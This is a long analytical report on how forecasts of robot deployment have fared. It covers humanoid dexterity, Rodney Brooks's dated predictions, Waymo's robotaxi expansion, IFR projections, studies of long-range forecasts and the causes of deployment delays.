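Companies pitch humanoid robots as able to do people's jobs without any change to the workplace. Brooks argues that this would require hands about as good as a person's. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but he says none has been strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robot hands are still two-finger grippers, a design from the 1960s, or suction cups.

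Companies hope that machine learning will give humanoid robots the manual skill they lack. Tesla and Figure planned to train their robots largely on video of people using their hands. Other developers taught computers to recognise speech, label images and write text in a similar way, by giving a learning system enough examples.

Brooks thinks the comparison fails because those systems depended on earlier work to capture and prepare their data. Before speech software learns from sound, engineers cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods that came partly from telephone research. People had also spent a long time learning to record and transmit sound, pictures and text. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so video shows a robot how a hand moves but not how hard it presses.

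The hand senses much that video doesn't capture. Its hairless skin has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several attempts and took about four times as long.

However, she did light the match, and she had relied on touch all her life. A machine that never had touch might learn to use other signals. One reader of the essay suggested infrared, ultrasound and motion sensors, and Brooks replied that he was arguing only against training on ordinary video. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity was well short of what factory jobs require.

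The designs of some other robots support Brooks's argument about touch. 1X has put touch sensors in NEO's new hands, and Amazon's Vulcan measures how hard it pushes when it reaches into a crowded bin. Musk says Tesla is still working through problems with the design of Optimus's AI.

The case for a ten-year delay is much weaker. Brooks admits that language models, which had no direct experience of the things they described, became far more fluent than he had expected. If companies add good touch sensors to their robots, they will collect some of the data he says they lack, and he does not calculate how long that would take.

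Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimated in 2025 that robots trained on demonstrations worked to within 1–3 cm. Agibot's robots at Longcheer worked to within 1 mm, which is at least ten times finer. But they were moving rigid tablets on a production line, while Holson's test tasks include hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. The Longcheer result shows that a humanoid can handle objects precisely, but not that it has dexterous fingers.

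#### Training data

Robot makers have to produce most of their training data, whereas language models could learn from the text of the internet. In the method Holson describes, a person guides a robot through a 10- to 30-second action hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to copy it. The person usually cannot feel what the robot touches.

Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise in what it calls an Optimus Academy. If 10,000 robots each made back-to-back 30-second attempts for ten hours a day, they would make 12 million attempts a day. Amazon trained its parcel-sorting model on 394,000 picks, and these robots would make that many attempts in about 20 minutes.

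Money is unlikely to stop Tesla's plan for a training academy of at least 10,000 humanoids. At IDC's average price of just under $30,000, 10,000 robots would cost about $300 million, while Tesla expects capital spending of about $20 billion in 2026. Durability is a bigger worry. If each hand lasted only a month, the academy would need 20,000 new hands every month. Tesla's first 10,000 or more robots would also be practising rather than doing paid work, so its early output figures would not measure commercial deployment.

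#### Falling over

Most walking humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to correct their balance. If one falls, its metal legs can swing quickly and hit someone hard. A two-legged robot may collapse when its power fails, whereas a wheeled one can usually stop. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot.

Size makes the problem worse. If a robot is *s* times larger in every direction, its mass is *s*³ times greater, so Brooks concludes that a robot of twice the size needs eight times the energy. For a simple fall he understates it, because the body also falls from a greater height:

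energy of a fall = mass × gravity × height of the centre of mass

When a robot is scaled up by a factor *s*, its mass grows as *s*³ and its height as *s*, so the energy released in a fall grows as *s*⁴. A robot twice the size releases 16 times as much. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up would release about 620 joules, as much as a 20 kg sack dropped from just over three metres.

Real robots do not scale exactly this way. Unitree's small G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg, so it would release roughly 230 joules. That is more than a third of the larger robot's energy, so people are not entirely safe beside the small one.

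A commenter on Brooks's essay, who wrote as one of Digit's makers, said that fencing a robot off in its own work cell was already accepted practice. He called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave the cell in an industrial setting, which points to late 2027. Brooks, who had once been too close to a Digit when it fell, replied, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not."

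Work cells let factories use humanoids now, but also weaken the case for the humanoid design. A fenced-off robot does not share a workspace with people, and a wheeled base with two arms could do many of the same jobs without the risk of falling. Legs are still useful on stairs or uneven floors.

#### Batteries

Battery life is the easiest problem to work around in a factory. Tesla said in 2022 that Optimus would have a 2.3 kWh battery, enough for about a day's work, and would use about 500 watts when walking briskly. At that rate the battery would last 4.6 hours. To last an eight-hour shift, the robot would have to average less than 290 watts, which is plausible only if it stands still much of the time.

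UBTECH's Walker S2, though, can change its own battery in about three minutes, so a swap every two hours would take up about 2% of its working time. Batteries matter more when a robot works far from a charging station or must be light enough to be safe.

### Scoring the other forecasts

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Score by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, before mid-2026 | 28,000 shipments for China | 2026 | Too low |
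| Morgan Stanley, mid-2026 | 50,000 shipments for China | 2026 | Probably close or too low |
| Bank of America | 90,000 shipments worldwide | 2026 | Open, and the count will matter |
| Agibot, July 2026 | 40,000–50,000 of its own shipments | 2026 | Probably too high |
| Agibot, July 2026 | Large-scale use in factories | 2026–27 | Open, with no agreed measure |
| Huang, March 2025 | "A few-years-away problem" | None given | Cannot be scored |
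| Commenter for Digit's makers, 2025 | A robot that can safely leave its work cell | Late 2027 | Open |
| Brooks, September 2025 | No profitable deployment with minimal dexterity | Late 2035 | Not contradicted so far |

Digit's paid work at Toyota does not refute Brooks's forecast, because carrying totes takes little dexterity and nobody has published the profit or loss. The forecast would be easier to score if he had defined "minimal dexterity". *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) has the same weakness, since it predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Brooks also expects walking humanoids to remain too unsafe for close contact with people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems. A safety certificate for a walking robot that works beside people would be a fairly clear test of that prediction.

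Brooks also expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change. He thinks future machines will have wheels, two-finger grippers and one to three arms, and that people will still call them humanoids. This has already begun, since IFR's survey counts robots with wheels as humanoids. If he is right, a forecast of a million humanoids could come true with machines that have neither legs nor human-like hands, and these would have to fit into workplaces much as other robots do.

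## Forecasts that came closer

Two forecasters have far better records than Foxconn or Tesla, though neither record is as good as it first looks. IFR, at first with the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), has projected the number of factory robots a few years ahead since the 1990s. Rodney Brooks, who started Rethink Robotics, published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has graded them every year since.

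### IFR's projections

A projection by IFR and UNECE, summarised in *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000), shows how the method works. World sales had fallen 16% in 1998, to 71,000 robots, mainly because of slumps in Japan and South Korea. The forecasters looked at orders, which had risen 36% in the first half of 1999, and estimated when old robots would wear out. Japanese factories had installed about 60,000 robots in 1990, and the forecasters expected companies to replace them around 2002. They projected sales of 97,000 robots in 2002 and a world stock of 800,000.

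The forecast a year later was more optimistic. *World survey reports boom in robot investment* (2001) put the world stock at 743,000 robots at the end of 1999 and projected 892,000 for the end of 2003.

| Made in | Projected quantity | Projection | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | World stock, end of 2002 | 800,000 | About 810,000 or fewer | Close, or a little high |
| 1999 | US stock, end of 2002 | 120,000 | About 120,000 | Close |
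| 2000 | World stock, end of 2003 | 892,000 | About 840,000 or fewer | At least 6% too high |
| 2000 | Robot vacuums sold by 2003 | Possibly over 250,000 | Up to about 650,000 | Probably too low |
| 2005 | Household robots sold, 2005–08 | 4.5 million | 3.2 million | 41% too high |
| 2025 | Factory robots installed in 2025 | 575,000 | About 601,000 | 4% too low |

The outcomes for 2002 and 2003 are estimates. The world figures assume steady growth from 743,000 robots in 1999 to the 1,035,016 that IFR had counted by the time of Foxconn's announcement in 2011. North American orders did not pass their 1999 record until 2005, so growth was probably slower in the early years and the true figures lower. The American estimate comes from the trade association's counts for 1995 and 2005. The vacuum figure is the number of household robots in use at the end of 2004 minus those sold that year, so it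 includes some lawnmowers.

The 6% error makes the 2000 projection look better than it was, because most of the robots in the 2003 count were already in use when the forecasters made the projection. They expected the stock to grow by 149,000, but it grew by about 97,000 at most, so they overestimated the growth by at least 50%.

The 1999 projection was the better of the two. Extending it by a year at its own growth rate of 2.7% gives about 820,000 robots for 2003. The forecasters raised that figure by about 70,000 after one good year, when world sales rose 15%. Relying on recent orders keeps a projection close to the actual figures for a year or so, but it also lets the optimism of a boom or the pessimism of a slump affect forecasts several years ahead.

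The 2025 projection was close partly because its errors cancelled out. The Robot Report's *IFR* (2025) says that IFR expected installations to grow slightly in Japan and about 10% a year in China until 2028. Installations fell 19% in Japan and rose 20% in China. If they had risen 10% in China, its factories would have installed about 30,000 fewer robots, and the world total would have been slightly below the projection.

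A simple trend line would have done about as well as IFR's forecast. Yearly robot installations more than doubled between 2014 and 2024, which means average growth of at least 7.2% a year. Another year at that rate gives about 581,000 installations for 2025, slightly closer to the actual figure than IFR's 575,000.

According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of robots in factories worldwide grew 9% in 2025 to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. China accounted for 59% of the year's installations. The United States installed almost 38,500 robots and overtook Japan, which installed 36,219. South Korea followed with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000.

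IFR now expects installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that rate they would reach about 750,000 in 2028, compared with the "over 700,000" IFR expected a year earlier. A recession is the main risk to this forecast. World sales fell by a third between 1990 and 1993, from over 81,000 robots to about 54,000.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks used three forms of prediction. "No earlier than 2028" means the event will not happen before 2028, so he is right if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. "By 2031" is right only if the event has happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Some predictions combine the first two forms to give a range of years.

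Many people thought Rodney Brooks was a pessimist in 2018. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reproduces 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his assessment none of those had come true.

#### Robotaxis

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. In August 2026, 16 months before 2028, he declared this prediction correct. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Brooks believed it would, but could not see how it would then grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027.

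Waymo passed ten cities within weeks. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 on September 2. Waymo launched in Las Vegas on September 14, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, put the new total at 16 metropolitan areas, though adding Las Vegas to Compton's count gives 15.

Waymo therefore has to roughly triple its number of cities to reach 50 by the end of 2027, and its last tripling took under nine months. It would have about 33 by then if it kept adding cities at the same monthly pace, or 45 to 48 if it tripled the number again. Brooks will probably be right, but by a much smaller margin than he thought. The result could also depend on how cities are counted, since a metropolitan area can contain several of the 100 biggest cities. Greater Phoenix, for example, includes Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale.

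Waymo's fleet has also grown. The company does not publish exact figures, so the table uses outside estimates. Brooks quotes the 2025 estimates, and *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's for 2026.

| Area | August 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 800 | Over 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | 500 | Over 900 |
| Phoenix | 400 | Over 500 |
| Austin | 100 | Over 300 |
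| Atlanta | 36 | Over 200 |
| Miami, Nashville, Dallas, Orlando and Houston | – | Over 500 |
| Total | 1,836 | Over 3,600 |

Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 51,000 rides a day, or roughly 24 for each car in the two big Californian fleets. This is clearly deployment, but the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so each paid mile costs Waymo almost twice as much as each mile driven.

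Other robotaxi companies have done much worse. General Motors suspended its Cruise service, the early leader in San Francisco, in late 2023 after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian, and closed it a year later. Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each front passenger seat. In October Musk said the fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year, but by November he said it would only double.

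Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. It had planned to start commercial service in London in September, but Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, reports that it still had no permit mid-month.

#### The people who assist the cars

Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, but they depend on several groups of people. Customer agents talk to passengers who report problems. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, remote staff look through the car's cameras and can tell it, for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Depot staff charge and clean the cars, and in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), one of them describes finding human faeces on the back seat.

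The companies do not disclose how often the cars request remote help. Brooks says people believe it is every few miles. If a car averages 15 miles an hour and requests help every three miles, it makes five requests an hour. If each takes half a minute to answer, one person can handle 24 cars, and 1,000 cars need about 42 people. Even at this rate, replacing drivers with remote assistants would remove most of the labour cost of driving.

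The arrangement is weakest when many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. If each of the 1,000 cars had made 20 requests an hour instead of five, Waymo would have needed about 167 people to answer them. Waymo then changed its software so the cars could act more decisively in a power cut.

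Rapid expansion also brings Waymo's cars into more unfamiliar situations. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that they keep encountering events they are not prepared to handle. If the cars request remote assistance more often per mile in new cities, its cost will grow faster than the fleet.

#### Care and parcels

In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2028 no robot would be able to physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. In August 2026 he called this prediction correct as well, because nobody had repeatedly demonstrated even one of these tasks. He thinks the real date is much later, and admits he was too optimistic about how soon governments would fund the basic research.

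Brooks gave the same date for robots that carry a parcel from a vehicle to a house and put it inside the front door. In 2019 a car maker and a humanoid company filmed such a delivery, with an almost empty pavement and only three steps to climb. Brooks sees little progress since then. The small food-delivery robots on some city streets do not meet his description, because a person loads the food, the customer takes it out and a remote operator deals with problems.

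Both early forecasts seem likely to be correct. For either to be wrong, a company would have to go from no convincing demonstration to a working product in 16 months. The home robots on sale in 2026 still relied on remote operators for ordinary chores.

#### How good is the record?

Brooks's success rate overstates his skill, because most of his predictions about robots are only that something will not happen before a given year. Anyone who had answered "not before 2028" to every question about robots would have done equally well on care and parcels. His forecast that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027 has the same weakness. Their share was under 8.5% in 2025, so the forecast will count as a success, even though he calls the date "probably wildly optimistic".

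His "by" dates are a harder test, and the results are mixed. He expected a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and counts this as a success because large language models took that place in 2023. He expected paying customers to be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that offer them have paused. He also thought a major city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now says this is "in grave danger". Only one of his predictions about robots, for dexterous hands, has a "by" date, which is 2040.

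Brooks also grades his own forecasts. For the 50-city forecast, he loosened his definition of "driverless" to include services with remote staff, which made the forecast easier to prove wrong. He did not do this for his forecast that no driverless taxi would serve arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points in a major city before 2032. At the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo already had a service that looked and felt like this, "8 years earlier than I predicted", but he still does not count the forecast as a miss because people assist the cars.

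This looks inconsistent, since he accepted the same kind of assistance in the 50-city case. The forecast's wording gives him a better defence, because Waymo chooses where to stop and rarely drops him at his own house. Most passengers would probably still say the service had arrived, so it is fairer to score this forecast as at least a partial miss.

He admits that he knew something big would follow deep learning but had no idea it would be language models. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket also surprised him. It had flown 46 times when he wrote his list and 582 times eight years later, growth of about 38% a year. He left a prediction that Bitcoin would fall to $200 off the list because he knew nothing about pricing it.

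Brooks deserves most credit for doubting the car executives' deadlines in 2018, when they were only a few years away. His record is good evidence that those deadlines were too early, but much weaker evidence that he can predict when a robot will arrive.

### Four time scales

Brooks attributes his results to keeping four time scales separate. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argues that forecasters go wrong when they infer one from another, for example by treating a laboratory result as a sign of imminent sales.

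| Stage | How long it takes | His main example |
|---|---|---|
| Research, from idea to solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks, from a 1943 model to image labelling in 2012 |
| Hype | No figure, but very fast | Advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco buses, absent in mid-2025 and soon everywhere |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix from 1969, Linux from 1991, and Microsoft's adoption of Linux in 2012 |
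| Change in the whole economy | More than 50 years of deployment at scale | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

The order of the stages is convincing, but the durations rest on a few examples he chose himself. Neural networks took about 70 years by his dates, far longer than his usual range for research. Microsoft's adoption is an odd endpoint for Linux, because a rival may be the last company to use it.

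His hardware example is self-driving cars. In 1987 he saw a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. Self-driving cars are still a tiny share of San Francisco's traffic. But the 1987 car was a research vehicle, so most of the time since then belongs to his research stage. The stage that began with the 2012 ride has lasted 14 years and is not over, and Waymo has reached about 15 cities.

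Other machines spread at different speeds. After the American car industry got its first robot, it took 15 years for half the large companies to have one, which fits Brooks's view. Amazon was running a million robots 13 years after it bought Kiva, and it did not have to wait for thousands of other companies to change how they worked.

### Studies of long-range forecasts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, tested forecasts of ten years or more for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. Her team collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents and determined the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened before or after the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For instance, RAND's 1964 panel expected household robots in 1988, 24 years ahead, so any year from 1981 to 1995 would have counted.

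| Method | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time. She concluded that every method beat guessing, but her test showed only that expert opinion was not significantly worse than chance.

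RAND's 1964 study supplied 60 of the 61 expert forecasts, so their low score is weak evidence about other panels, although it fits Sackman's doubts about Delphi. Success rates for numerical trends varied widely by source, with 68% for one NASA document and 20% for a UN report on agriculture.

The length of the forecast made almost no difference to the success rate, which was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. This is partly because the scoring rule allows three years of error on a ten-year forecast and nine on a 30-year one. In an earlier study by Fye, Mullins and colleagues, which used the same rule, the success rate of technology forecasts fell from about 38% for forecasts of up to ten years to 14% for longer ones.

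The rule can also be harsh on short-range forecasts of quantities that change slowly. IFR's forecast of 892,000 robots for 2003 was about 6% too high by the estimate above, but assuming the same steady growth, the stock did not reach that level until about the start of 2006. A forecast made three years ahead is allowed an error of only about one year, so IFR's would count as a failure.

Mullins also found that events were as likely to come early as late, which would be surprising if robot forecasts were typical. But she could measure timing only for the 236 of 423 forecasts in her analysis whose events had happened, and she had already removed 12 whose errors exceeded 23 years. Many of the most optimistic forecasts are therefore missing from the comparison.

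Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable result. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each for accuracy from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.76.

Their standard was much easier to meet than deployment. A forecast counted as entirely true if a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the developed world. Pepper and Baxter would both have passed on the day they went on sale. The two authors chose this test because whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and wars as well as technology.

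Even on this test, forecasts about physical things did worse. Forecasts about technologies for sensing, communicating and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a review by Albright that found a similar split in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half of the rest.

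## What delayed deployment across the cases

The table lists forecasts that have come due or whose makers have already moved the date. The possible causes of delay are technical capability, cost, reliability, integration and a fall in demand. Choosing the main cause means judging which obstacle would have had to disappear for buyers to install many more robots on time.

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Size of the miss | Main cause | Second cause |
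|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American factories | 50,000–150,000 robots in 1990 | About 37,000 | 1.4 to 4.1 times too high, 4 to 15 years early | Cost, because buyers wanted quick returns | Fall in car makers' orders |
| General Motors | 14,000 robots in 1990 | No published count, almost certainly fewer | Unknown | Integration | Technical capability in assembly |
| Foxconn | 1 million robots by 2014 | About 40,000 in 2016 | 96% short, two years after the deadline | Cost of refitting for each new phone | Technical capability |
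| Rethink's Baxter | A "revolution" among small manufacturers | Just over 1,000 robots sold by September 2015 | No number to score | Technical capability | Integration |
| Amazon's Vulcan | Wider use in 2026 | Wider use expected in 2027 | About a year | Technical capability | Reliability |
| Household robots | Widespread by 1988 | Robot vacuums from 2001, no general housekeeper by 2026 | 13 years for a vacuum, at least 38 for a housekeeper | Technical capability | Reliability |
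| Household robot sales | 4.5 million in 2005–08 | 3.2 million | 41% too high, about a year early | Unclear | Unclear |
| Tesla's Optimus | About 10,000 built in 2025 | A few hundred by August | Probably over 90% short | Technical capability | Reliability |

Foxconn's plan also needed more robots than anyone could have supplied by 2014, so it would have missed its date even without the obstacles in the table.

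### Japan and the United States

Japan had almost five times as many factory robots as the United States in the 1980s, although factories in both countries could buy much the same machines. Tani assumed robot prices were similar everywhere because makers traded robots internationally. His 1985 figures support this, with American buyers paying an average of about $29,200 for an imported robot and Japanese buyers paying about $32,800 for one made at home. The averages cover different mixes of machines, but they make it hard to argue that American factories lacked affordable robots. Mansfield found that Japan's advantage in robotics grew as the work moved from research towards the market, which also suggests that Japan's strength was in using robots.

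Robot use differs widely between countries, even after accounting for factory pay. ITIF's *Robots and International Economic Development* (2021) uses factory pay to estimate how quickly a robot should pay for itself in each country, and predicts robot use from that. South Korea had 2.4 times as many robots as predicted, while Britain had 73% fewer and Australia 80% fewer. Pay alone is a crude predictor, because a country with few car or electronics factories has less work that suits robots. But the machines themselves cannot explain gaps this wide, since all these countries could import them.

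The United States also trails China, where wages are much lower. ITIF's *I Haven't Worked in Industry, But I'm Right About America's Robot Problem* (2025) attributes this to official pressure on Chinese companies and massive subsidies. A $93,000 robot system that replaces one worker earning $20,000 a year, and costs $12,000 a year to run, would pay for itself in 11.6 years, or in 5.8 years if the government covered half the price. If the factory also ran two shifts, so that the robot replaced two workers and cost $18,000 a year to run, the payback period would fall to 2.1 years. Subsidies cannot fully explain China's lead, however, because its robot boom began before its national robotics strategy.

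Cost was the main cause of delay in the United States because many American firms insisted on returns of 30% or more, while Japanese firms often accepted 20%. The slump in car makers' orders mattered less. Without it, American factories would have had about 10,000 more robots in 1990, which is roughly three-quarters of the error in the lowest forecast for that year but less than a tenth of the error in the highest.

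### The price of the arm

Rethink and Foxconn both had arms at about half their rivals' price, but neither put many into factories. This suggests that the arm's price was not the main obstacle, since Rethink should otherwise have outsold Universal Robots.

Rethink's Baxter fell short because of its design, not the state of robotics, since Universal's rigid arms could already do what Rethink's customers wanted. By contrast, neither Amazon nor Tesla could have solved its problem by buying a better robot hand from a competitor.

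Changing a robot's job is still expensive. Fortune (2025) reported that people are often the better option when manufacturers need flexibility, because industrial robots suit predetermined tasks. The article covered Foxconn's joint venture with Intrinsic, an Alphabet company that writes software to make industrial robots easier to adapt. Foxconn was therefore still working on this problem 14 years after Terry Gou promised a million robots.

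General Motors and Amazon both had plenty of money. GM connected hundreds of new machines at Hamtramck and ran them with a new workforce. Amazon started with one simple job, carrying a standard shelf across a floor that people rarely entered, and repeated it in building after building. These different approaches to integration probably best explain why their results differed, although Amazon's robots also benefited from 30 more years of progress in computing.

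### How much failure a job can bear

Robot vacuums reached millions of homes with much cruder technology than a picking robot needs, because their failures cost almost nothing. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

highest tolerable failure rate = value of labour saved per attempt ÷ cost of one failure

The table uses a value of $20 an hour for housework and $25 for warehouse work. It leaves out the price of the robot, so a real machine has to do better than these rates.

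| Job | Labour saved per attempt | Cost of one failure | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum, one daily run | $2.86 | $0.17, for half a minute to free it | It could get stuck on every run |
| Warehouse pick, two minutes to clear a failure | $0.06 | $0.83 | 7.5% |
| Warehouse pick, failure also ruins a $10 product | $0.06 | $10.83 | 0.6% |
| Putting away one dish, failure breaks a $5 glass | $0.07 | $5.00 | 1.3% |

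Amazon's Vulcan failed on 3.2% of its picks, not counting simple misses. At that rate, it would save labour if someone only had to clear up each failure, but it would lose money if each failure also ruined a $10 product.

Hudson and colleagues at Amazon give a similar reason for the long delay in automating stowing. Robots had to handle a wide variety of items quickly and with very few defects. A working robot also has to leave each item where the next picker can see and reach it, which Amazon's public contests did not require.

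Sankaran and Knepper (2019), in *Usability Squared*, report that robots in very large warehouse fleets completely block one another's paths only a few times a year. They argue that companies should let a person reset a robot when this happens instead of designing a system that prevents it entirely.

### Capability and reliability are hard to separate

Engineers can often make a robot more reliable by giving it less to do. Each of Amazon's stowing robots chooses from up to 32 waiting items, and software estimates the risk of putting each one into a particular bin. If the software rejects more of the risky matches, the robot drops fewer items but leaves more for people to stow. Vulcan's picking software makes the same trade-off. Its shortfall therefore looks like poor reliability when measured against the picks it attempted, and like limited capability when measured against all the picks Amazon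 assigned to it.

Robots also need the skill of recovering from failures. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka et al., 2022) explains that robots can be quite skilled at isolated tasks but can rarely work out what has gone wrong when they fail. A technician then has to find the fault, which is often tedious and takes considerable knowledge of robotics. Lacking this one skill makes a robot less reliable and more expensive to run. The paper draws on a single project and does not measure how often this happens.

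A rough way to separate missing capability from poor reliability is to let the robot work slowly on prepared objects. About half the teams in Amazon's 2015 contest scored nothing under those conditions, so their robots lacked the capability. Vulcan can handle most of the items it attempts, so reliability is a larger part of its remaining problem. Tesla has published too little about Optimus to show which cause matters more. For Vulcan and Optimus, the order of the two causes in the table could reasonably be reversed.

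Cost and capability both delayed deployment at Foxconn too. iClarified reported in 2012 that some of Foxconn's robot arms could do only simple jobs, such as moving a component, while people still polished the iPhone's metal casing. Better arms would have removed the capability limit, but Foxconn would still have had to pay to refit for each new phone.

### The forecasters' errors

Many of these obstacles were visible in advance, but forecasters made mistakes that hid them.

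Some forecasters assumed that an early growth rate would continue. Hunt and Hunt reported that GM went from 302 robots in 1980 to 1,758 in April 1982, though not all of them were working. From there, GM needed to add only about 27% more robots a year to reach 14,000 by the end of 1990, which must have looked easy. But most of its early robots did welding and painting, which robots could already do. The plan depended on assembly work that robots had barely started doing, and GM planned to install 76% of its assembly robots after 1985.

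Extending a growth rate sometimes works. Amazon's fleet grew about 47% a year for 11 years, the same rate that Tani's equation projected for factory robots. Amazon could keep up this pace because it owned the buildings and most of its robots did the same kind of work in each one. American robot makers, by contrast, had to find new customers and new tasks.

Another error is treating a demonstration as a product. A former partner of Rethink told Crowe that the company described features of Sawyer, Baxter's successor, as if they were already built in, but that they worked only in a very narrow range of applications. Brooks later warned against this mistake in his account of time scales.

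People also mistook targets for predictions. According to Holcombe, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee described Foxconn as moving swiftly towards its target of a million robots when it had about 3% of them. Forecasters can be too optimistic even without a sales motive. Up to 90% of the participants in the University of Michigan's Delphi survey worked for companies that used robots, yet their forecast for 1990 matched Joseph Engelberger's.

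Counting robots instead of the work they do can make progress look faster or slower than it is. BTW Media notes that Amazon's million robots are a large fleet, not a million autonomous workers. Output per employee is a better measure of what automation achieves. GeekWire cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that the number of packages Amazon shipped annually per employee rose from 175 to nearly 3,870 over a decade. Robots alone cannot explain this 22-fold increase. Amazon also took over much of its delivery from outside carriers in those years, which probably accounts for a large part of the rise.

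Forecasters also ignored business cycles, sometimes after warning about them. Hunt and Hunt wrote in 1983 that the robot industry could not expect to escape recessions and would become more vulnerable to them as robots took up more of its customers' investment budgets. Yet they forecast average growth of at least 30% a year until 1990. According to Tech Monitor, American robot sales fell 15% in 1986, from 6,748 to 5,713, after GM, which had bought 40% of the robots, began to reconsider its plans.

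Robot production fell in Japan too, by 29.4% in 1992, according to Tech Monitor. American Machinist reports that Japanese factories installed 50,500 robots in 2005, the most since 1991. A forecast that installations would pass their 1991 level within a few years would still not have come true by 2005.

William Tanner and William Adolfson handled this risk better in a study of the car industry that Hunt and Hunt describe. They made one forecast for continued weak car sales and others for a recovery, with and without investment incentives, so readers could see how much the forecasts depended on the economy.

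Finally, forecasters often assumed that people would keep working as they had before. GM planned its robots around the labour costs of its existing factories, but NUMMI matched the productivity of GM's high-tech plants by reorganising the work, according to the University of Texas project. Robots can also make the people around them faster. Hudson and colleagues expect people to stow 4.5% more items an hour if robots take over the top rows of Amazon's shelves, which would raise people's average from 243 to about 254. A robot that stowed 224 items an hour would then be 12% slower than people, rather than 8%.

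### Have robots spread to new kinds of work?

Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026), in *Where can AI be used?*, sorted the robots in IFR's data by the work they did. Between 2015 and 2024, the share of robots in most activities changed by only a few percentage points. The largest exception was "modifying physical objects", mostly cleaning robots, whose share rose from about 66% to 76%. By contrast, AI software was used in more than twice as many activities in 2024 as in 2022.

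Cai and colleagues acknowledge that part of this stability may come from IFR's fairly fixed categories, but they argue that IFR would probably have added categories if robots had taken on many new jobs. They could compare shares but not numbers, because IFR's samples differed from year to year.

A larger problem is that the measure gives a $300 vacuum the same weight as a welding arm. Floor cleaners made up 76.7% of the 20.8 million robots in the 2024 data, while the 542,000 industrial robots that factories installed that year would be about 2.6%. Factories could double their purchases, or put every new robot to a different use, and most of the shares would hardly move. The study is good evidence that no new use of robots has sold in numbers close to those of robot vacuums, but weak evidence that industrial uses have not grown or changed.

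Sankaran and Knepper described a similar pattern in 2019. They counted industrial arms, Kiva's warehouse robots and iRobot's vacuums as the successes of the previous three decades, and found that new successes were hard to achieve. Waymo's driverless taxis would now count as a success too.

Sankaran and Knepper blame a shortage of people who understand a whole robot system. A programmer with a basic background can assemble a working web service from ready-made parts, but a robot builder may need to know about motion planning, electronics and several other fields. Few people have that range of knowledge, so companies attempt few applications. Sankaran and Knepper want researchers to build simpler tools so that experts in farming or health care can develop robots themselves.

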